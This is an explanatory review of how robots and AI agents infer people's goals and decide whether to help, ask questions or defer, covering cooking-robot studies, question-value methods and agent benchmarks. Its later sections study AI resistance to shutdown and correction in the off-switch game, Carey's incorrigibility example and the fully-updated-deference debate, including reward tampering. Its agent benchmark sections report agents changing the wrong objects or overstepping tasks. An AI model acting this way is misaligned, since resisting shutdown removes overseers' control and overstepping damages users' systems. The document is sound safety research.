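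The robot plans a few turns ahead and takes the first step of the sequence with the highest total score, so it can help before it is sure of the goal. Suppose pasta and soup have equal weights, fetching salt has a relevance of 0.6 to each, and fetching the colander has a relevance of 0.9 to pasta and 0 to soup. Salt scores 1.2 and the colander 0.9, so the robot fetches the salt. It can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough, and did so about twice per task.

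The researchers simulated 967 cooking tasks. In each, the cook stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and made one of 30 recipes, which took about 23 steps on average. The robot didn't have the list of recipes. The table shows how often its first guess was right, how often the true goal was among its first three guesses, and how many steps were unnecessary. The simulated cook never made a mistake, so the robot took all the unnecessary steps.

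| Method | First guess right | In first three | Mistakes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Larger language model alone | 45.4% | 74.9% | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD (first version) | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

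GOOD and BALI without questions had almost the same accuracy, but GOOD made nearly three times as many mistakes. Accuracy depends only on the first guess, so it doesn't show how close the robot was when that guess was wrong. The true goal was missing from GOOD's first three guesses about five times as often as from BALI's. Accuracy also counts all wrong guesses equally. A robot that expects white sauce when the cook wants red can still boil the pasta, but one that expects a smoothie will probably get in the way.

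How well the robot helps also depends on how it uses its guesses. In this test, when choosing an action, GOOD considered only its top goal, didn't plan ahead, and ignored what the cook had already done. So BALI's advantage may come more from better planning than from better inference. Similarly, of the two language models used on their own, the larger one guessed the goal correctly less often but made fewer mistakes. A designer who wants a useful robot should therefore measure mistakes directly, and preferably how serious they are.

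Having the list still helped. Without questions, BALI's mistakes fell from 4.9 to 1.9 when it was given the 30 recipes. But the true goal was among its first three guesses less often with the list, 88.9% of the time instead of 98.1%. More information shouldn't make a robot's guesses worse, so the scoring was probably more lenient when the robot could describe goals in its own words.

Ghose and colleagues report inconsistent figures for BALI when it could ask questions but didn't have the list. Its last wrong guess came only 6–7% of the way through a task on average, which would make it right at least 93% of the time, but they report 75–79%. The figures for BALI without questions are consistent. Its last wrong guess came about 60% of the way through, so the robot often remained unsure for more than half the task.

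They also tried a real robot arm with three people from their research group, using mock ingredients. When one person asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie, the robot started blending before that person had fetched everything. It needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step.

### Preferences that demonstrations leave open

A robot can know the goal and still miss something about how the person wants it done. Suppose Ana shows the robot how to carry a full pot by carrying it three times. She keeps it almost level each time, but passes 20, 60 and 110 centimetres from a shelf of glass jars. The robot can be fairly sure she cares about keeping the pot level. It can't tell whether she doesn't care how close the pot gets to the jars, or cares but wasn't thinking about them.

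Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this by giving each feature of a path its own rationality parameter:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ(path))

Φᵢ is the amount of feature i, such as distance from the jars. θᵢ is how much the person values that feature, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it during the demonstration. If either βᵢ or θᵢ is zero, the product is zero, so the demonstrations look the same whether the person didn't attend to the feature or doesn't value it.

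With the ASQ method, the observer looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. What counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the observer first simulates demonstrators who attend to different combinations of features and records how much each feature varies. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of features that the person most probably neglected, tells the person it is uncertain about them, and asks for new demonstrations. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it gives the neglected features a high β in the new ones and a low β in the old ones.

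In simulations of a robot arm carrying a coffee cup, this generally recovered people's preferences with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then ran a study with twelve people and a real arm. The robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, after showing what it had learned, or while naming the feature it was unsure about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward function improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, and became slightly worse in the other two cases.

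The difference was statistically significant, but most of it seems to come from the change in β. When the researchers applied the same change to all three sets of demonstrations, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature still matters, because otherwise the robot has no good reason to assume the person was attending to it. People found the three approaches equally tiring and had no clear favourite. In this study the robot always named the right feature, so only the simulations tested whether it could find that feature itself.

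ASQ can choose only from features that someone has already given it. If distance from the jars isn't one of them, the robot won't notice that it varies. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), when the robot's current reward function doesn't explain a demonstration, a language model suggests a missing feature, such as the height from which someone waters a plant, and writes code to measure it. The robot adds the feature, learns new weights and checks whether its predictions have improved. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets the user point out missing features in ordinary language and uses demonstrations to learn how much each one matters.

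### Goals that nobody proposes

All these methods are limited to goals that their proposer can express. The proposer in Block Words always generates a word, so the method could never infer that someone was sorting the blocks by colour. A language model can express far more goals, but it may still not generate a particular one.

In one Block Words scenario, the word was "chump", a possible goal that rarely comes to mind, and the early moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and the combined method with two samples didn't propose it until then either. Evidence can outweigh a low prior, but it has no effect on a goal that hasn't been proposed. The exact model also gave "chump" a low prior, yet it assigned the word a substantial probability earlier.

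Tests of open-ended methods probably make this problem look smaller than it is. BALI's simulated cooks made dishes such as pasta, salad and oatmeal, and a language model wrote their initial preferences. GOOD used language models as its simulated users. A language model would readily suggest goals like these. A harder test would use goals from people with unusual habits, or goals that the model seldom proposes when shown the same scene.

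A plausible proposal can also end the search too early. Once the robot has added sterilising, the probability of "something else" falls to 5%, and the robot has little reason to keep looking. But people also boil jars to soak off old labels. Suppose this goal is half as common as sterilising and explains the pot and the jars equally well. If the robot had thought of it, it would give sterilising a probability of about 63% instead of 91%, and soaking off labels 31%. The robot is therefore too confident in sterilising, even if that is the real goal.

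## Deciding whether to help, ask or hold back

To decide what to do, the robot has to consider how likely its guess is to be right, how much good acting on it would do if it is right, and how much harm if it is wrong. Suppose the robot could lay the table while Ana works. This is worth 3 if she is making a meal, because it saves her the trouble, and -3 if she isn't, because the plates will take up the space she needs for hot jars. Doing nothing is worth 0.

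With only tea, pasta and soup on its list, the robot assigns a 94% probability to a meal after Ana puts the jars in the pot. The expected value of laying the table is then 0.94 × 3 − 0.06 × 3, or about +2.6, so the robot gets out the plates. If the list also includes "something else", with a probability of 57%, the probability of a meal is only 40%. The expected value of laying the table is then 0.40 × 3 − 0.60 × 3, or −0.6, so the robot should not lay it.

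In general, if a correct guess gains G and a wrong one loses L, acting is better than doing nothing when:

P(guess is correct) > L / (G + L)

Here the threshold is 0.5. If the plates might knock over a jar of boiling jam, making L 30, the threshold rises to 0.91. The same estimate can therefore justify one action and rule out another. A robot that is 60% sure Ana is making pasta can put the salt within her reach, but it shouldn't add any to the water.

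### When a question is worth asking

The robot could also ask Ana whether she is making a meal. Suppose the interruption has a value of −0.5 for her and she answers truthfully. The robot then lays the table only if she says yes, so asking has an expected value of 3p − 0.5, where p is the probability that she is making a meal.

| Candidate list | Probability of a meal | Lay the table | Ask first | Do nothing |
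|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, pasta, soup | 0.94 | +2.6 | +2.3 | 0 |
| The same, with "something else" | 0.40 | −0.6 | +0.7 | 0 |

The value of the question, meaning the difference between asking and the best alternative, is −0.3 with the shorter list and +0.7 with the longer one. Omitting the goal therefore makes the robot choose the wrong action and also makes a question look like a waste of Ana's time.

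With these numbers, the robot should ask when p is between 0.17 and 0.83. Eric Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* discussed how to combine automated help with direct control by the user, using LookOut, a system that managed meetings, as an example. Course slides by Mutlu summarise Horvitz's analysis as two threshold probabilities. The assistant acts above the upper one, does nothing below the lower one and starts a dialogue in between. As the penalty for interrupting the user grows, the thresholds move closer together. In the table-laying example, they meet when the penalty for a question is 1.5, and above that asking is never the best choice.

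Mutlu's slides add two checks that these probabilities don't cover: whether this is a good moment to help, and whether the user can easily dismiss or correct the help. Even if Ana wants the table laid, the robot shouldn't start while she is carrying boiling water past it.

### Choosing the question

Designers often can't put numbers on gains and losses, so they measure how uncertain the robot is instead. BALI, the cooking robot that Ghose and colleagues developed, uses entropy:

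H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

Entropy is zero when the robot is certain of the goal, and reaches its maximum, log n, when n goals are equally likely. BALI asks a question when:

H > C(t) × log n

C(t) is the penalty for interrupting. It is highest just after a question and falls linearly to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several questions in a row.

With probabilities of 0.06 for tea and 0.47 each for pasta and soup, the entropy is 80% of its maximum. If C, the threshold for asking, falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over five minutes, the robot can ask again about 50 seconds after its last question. But most of the uncertainty is between pasta and soup, which doesn't affect whether the robot should lay the table. Adding "something else" as an option lowers the percentage to 77%, even though a question is now far more useful for deciding whether to lay the table.

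To choose a question, BALI calculates how much the possible answers to each one would reduce the entropy on average. "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a fruit parfait, since either answer eliminates one of them. For simplicity, BALI treats all answers as equally likely, which overvalues a question if the person would hardly ever give its only informative answer. BALI also decides whether to ask before it checks whether any question would help much.

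An October 2026 paper values questions by their results instead. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help choose a flight. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the matter. Their measure is:

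value of a question = expected result after asking − expected result of carrying on

"Carrying on" includes any questions the assistant would ask later without prompting, so a question is credited only for what it adds. During training, the assistant repeatedly continues from the same point in a conversation, both with and without asking the question first. A small program, the controller, learns from the average difference to predict each question's value. The finished assistant asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is positive.

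The value of a question also depends on how well the assistant uses the answer, since asking achieves nothing if it ignores the answer and does harm if it misuses it. Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring these values as the assistant learns. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings and beat its strongest rival by 13.2 percentage points in travel planning.

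This training requires an environment that can replay a conversation with the same hidden goal, which is possible with simulated users but not with Ana. A designer could train the robot in simulated kitchens, but if nobody in them ever sterilised jars, the controller could not learn that asking about jars can be valuable.

Questions can also settle how someone wants a task done. When Ana's demonstrations with the full pot left it unclear whether she cared about the glass jars, a robot using ASQ would have asked her for more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead has the robot show the person two possible paths and ask which is better.

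Their robot first sorts the features of a path into those the person demonstrated carefully, those it assumes don't matter, and the rest. It keeps what it learned about the first group and discards its conclusions about the last. It then looks for the two paths it would learn most from asking the person to compare. These usually differ in the features it is unsure about, so Ana might see two paths that keep the pot equally level but pass the jars at different distances. The robot also tells her to concentrate on that distance.

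In simulations with few questions, starting from these revised beliefs worked up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In a user study, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and worked better together. However, after giving an explanation, the robot assumes the person considered only the features it named. If Ana chose a path because it was shorter, the robot would wrongly conclude she has a view about the jars. The robot also can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list.

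### What agents do with vague instructions

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, face the same choice when a user's instruction leaves something unspecified. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a server. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, 2,208 in all, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake could spread to a shared live system. The agents could act without anyone confirming each command, and an automatic check recorded what they changed.

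When agents acted, they crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent, by changing the wrong object, doing more than the task required, or both. Across all runs, including those in which the agent took no action, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. The table shows how often agents that acted did exactly what the user intended.

| What varied in the instruction | Clearest or least risky version | Vaguest or most risky version |
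|---|---|---|
| Which object to act on | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| What to do | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| How far a mistake could spread | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Vague targets, such as "the old one", did by far the most damage. The agents usually picked a plausible object and went ahead. They also acted almost as often when the stakes were high, in 64.0% of runs where a mistake could spread and 65.5% where it couldn't. In the earlier formula, L rose but the agents' threshold hardly changed.

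Agents asked a question in anywhere from 1.7% of runs, for DeepSeek-v4 in a program called OpenCode, to 44.5%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The surrounding software also affected the rate. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option. Agents asked more often when the target was vague but not consistently more often when a mistake could spread, perhaps because a vague target, unlike danger, suggests an obvious question such as "Which branch?"

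Several of these models were small or inexpensive, and the tests removed the confirmation steps that many users keep. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often today's best agents make such mistakes in ordinary use.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of missing information: the goal, the context (such as which file to use) and the constraints on what the agent may do. They took 48 tasks with complete instructions and made each kind of information either ambiguous or absent. Five models, each in four programs, attempted every version three times, giving 20,160 runs. The table shows averages across the ambiguous and absent versions.

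| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Unclear goal | 19.9% | 93.4% | 18.8% |
| Unclear context | 25.7% | 91.8% | 23.6% |
| Unclear constraints | 74.9% | 25.7% | 16.9% |

Unclear goals reduced completion by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced compliance by 73 points but completion by only 2, so a test that measured only completion would have missed the problem. Part of the drop in compliance was unavoidable, because an agent can't reliably follow a constraint that nobody has mentioned. But even when the constraint was ambiguous rather than missing, the agents followed it in only 46.6% of runs.

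Asking questions would probably have helped much more with unclear goals than with unclear constraints. The agents received no replies, so the researchers estimated the benefit by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's result when given complete instructions. This raised success by about 15 points for unclear goals but only 3 for unclear constraints. An agent with an unclear goal often gets stuck and has to ask, whereas one with an unclear constraint can finish the job without noticing that anything is missing. Similarly, Ana's robot might ask which jars to fetch but not whether it may move her grandmother's vase to reach them.

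AI research assistants that search the web and write long reports also tend to guess what the user wants. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how three junior researchers rephrased their questions after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first, most often the scope. When the team removed such details from test questions, the assistants' reports met users' needs less well, but the cited sources supported the reports' claims about as often as before. Checking the citations therefore wouldn't reveal that an assistant had answered a different question from the one the user meant.

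The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of everyday use, which found that on complex tasks Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. Some form of human oversight accompanied 87% of agents' actions through Anthropic's programming interface on simple tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Users thus rely more on the agent to notice its own uncertainty when the work is harder. The figures don't show whether Claude Code asked about the right things.

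### When to depart from an order

Even when Ana gives an explicit order, the robot has to decide whether to follow it, because people sometimes ask for things that defeat their own purposes. If she absent-mindedly tells it to pour boiling jam into a cold jar, the glass may crack, and she would probably prefer it to warm the jar first. But a robot that overrules her whenever it thinks it knows better could be dangerous.

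Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this trade-off with a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person values each feature of the outcome, then takes the action that looks best. They define:

autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's choice − expected reward of following the order

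If the robot's model is correct and it averages over all the preferences that remain possible, its advantage over simply obeying is never negative. The advantage is zero at every step only if the person always gives the best possible order. The robot can do better than the person because many orders together reveal her preferences more reliably than any single order does. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

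The result changes if the robot's model is missing something the person cares about. Suppose Ana tells the robot to keep the empty jars in boiling water for ten minutes, but its model of what she cares about includes only time, fuel and washing-up. No preferences about those three things would make boiling empty jars worthwhile, so the robot concludes that she has made a mistake and turns off the hob.

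In simulations, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. This is a reason to give a robot's model too many features rather than too few. With a richer model, the robot takes longer to notice that a goal is missing, but it also takes longer to decide that an order is a mistake.

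Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. It applies to a robot that estimates a person's preferences by finding those that make the person's orders most probable. After a single order, the robot should nearly always agree with that order, because some set of preferences will usually explain it. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period and checks whether it can find preferences that justify each order on its own. If it often can't, its model is probably missing features and it should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

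### Letting the person stop the robot

The robot could also announce that it is about to lay the table and give Ana a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a similar choice, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If Ana never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 3p, the same as asking her when asking has no downside. This is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, whatever p is.

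If she makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 3p − 3e, while acting at once is worth 6p − 3. Waiting is then better than acting only if:

e < 1 − p

The robot should let Ana overrule it if she is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. If its list contains only tea, pasta and soup, it thinks it has a 6% chance of being wrong, so it would ignore her if it believed she was wrong 10% of the time. If the list also includes "something else", the robot no longer prefers to act at once, and letting her decide is better than doing nothing as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. Whether the robot is willing to be stopped therefore depends on whether its uncertainty is realistic.

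This analysis also assumes that both sides see the same situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a helpful system can have new reasons to avoid being switched off when it and the person have different information. For example, a robot that can see a pan about to boil over may have reason not to wait for a decision from someone who can't see it.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that deference based on uncertainty is too fragile, because it fails when the system's model contains the kind of mistake that people would want to correct. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

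The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the person, so neither an order nor a shutdown instruction gives it a reason to stop. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, which lowers the person's expected payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person can expect to lose overall, whatever instructions they give.

If the designer programs the robot to obey every shutdown instruction without evaluating it, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This is worth 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will take a route on which nobody can shut it down if one is available.

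Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot want to shut down even when it is working properly, so it does nothing useful. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned leaves it with no strong preference, so it will avoid the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

Carey also points out a weakness in Milli and colleagues' test. A robot that can't tell two actions apart may predict a person's orders perfectly and still do the wrong thing. If it can't distinguish turning the hob off from turning it down, for example, it will pass the test but leave the hob on low whenever Ana wants it off. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown program that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

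### The problem of fully updated deference

Deference based on uncertainty can also disappear as the robot learns. If it learns what Ana wants, this does little harm, because it will usually do what she would have told it to do. But if her goal isn't on its list of possible goals, it can become just as confident in a wrong one. After watching her sterilise twenty batches of jars, the robot that knew only tea, pasta and soup was more than 99.9% sure she was making soup. By the rule above, it would then overrule her if it thought she was wrong more than once in a thousand decisions.

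Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents an exchange about it between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which develops assistance games.

In the article's example, a powerful AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, but it can't tell which of the other two they want. Guessing would achieve only half the possible value on average, so the AI would do better to let people take over if they would achieve more than that.

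However, the AI would judge it even better to prevent the shutdown, find out which of the two things people want, and then make that. If people actually want something that isn't on the AI's list, the result could be disastrous. The AI may also resist shutdown from the start because it foresees that it will eventually learn all it can.

Russell replies that the argument depends on a badly designed prior. The AI can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave the true goal zero probability, which they should never do. As long as it remains uncertain, it has reason to act cautiously and ask permission. It needs permission even to gather more information, unless doing so is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell adds that a small error might not matter much, since an AI serving a goal 0.1% different from the true one would probably still do far more for people than they could do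 for themselves.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop deferring once it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. It will then act on the average of the remaining possibilities, and Yudkowsky expects that average to be far from what people value under any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write. An AI with a perfect rule would serve people well, but it still wouldn't let them change the rule.

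Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct. The theory of goal inference suggests this is a real risk. Berk's result shows that more evidence doesn't correct an observer whose list of possible goals excludes the true one. Russell's remedy is to include it, but a prior broad enough to cover every goal anyone could describe is impossible to compute. Even a complete list isn't enough, because the observer also needs a good account of how people choose and make mistakes. Without one, it may interpret a desperate attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

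*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to a more basic assumption of assistance games, which is that a person has a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) for the agent to be uncertain about. If some of Ana's values can't be compared on a single scale, none of the functions the agent considers will be the right one, however many it adds. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that deference works when an agent is realistically uncertain and correctly models people as the source of its goals, but adds that this result weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person is irrational.

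Other researchers therefore want to make a system defer regardless of what it has learned. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a formal result against relying only on maximising expected reward. In its model, the agent gets no reward for shutting down, but gets more for tampering with its own reward than for any ordinary action.

A switch that cuts the power would be a simple and fairly reliable safeguard for Ana's robot, because the robot has few ways to interfere with it. A more capable system might find a way around the switch, so its designers would also have to ensure that it had no reason to look for one, even when it is wrong about what people want.
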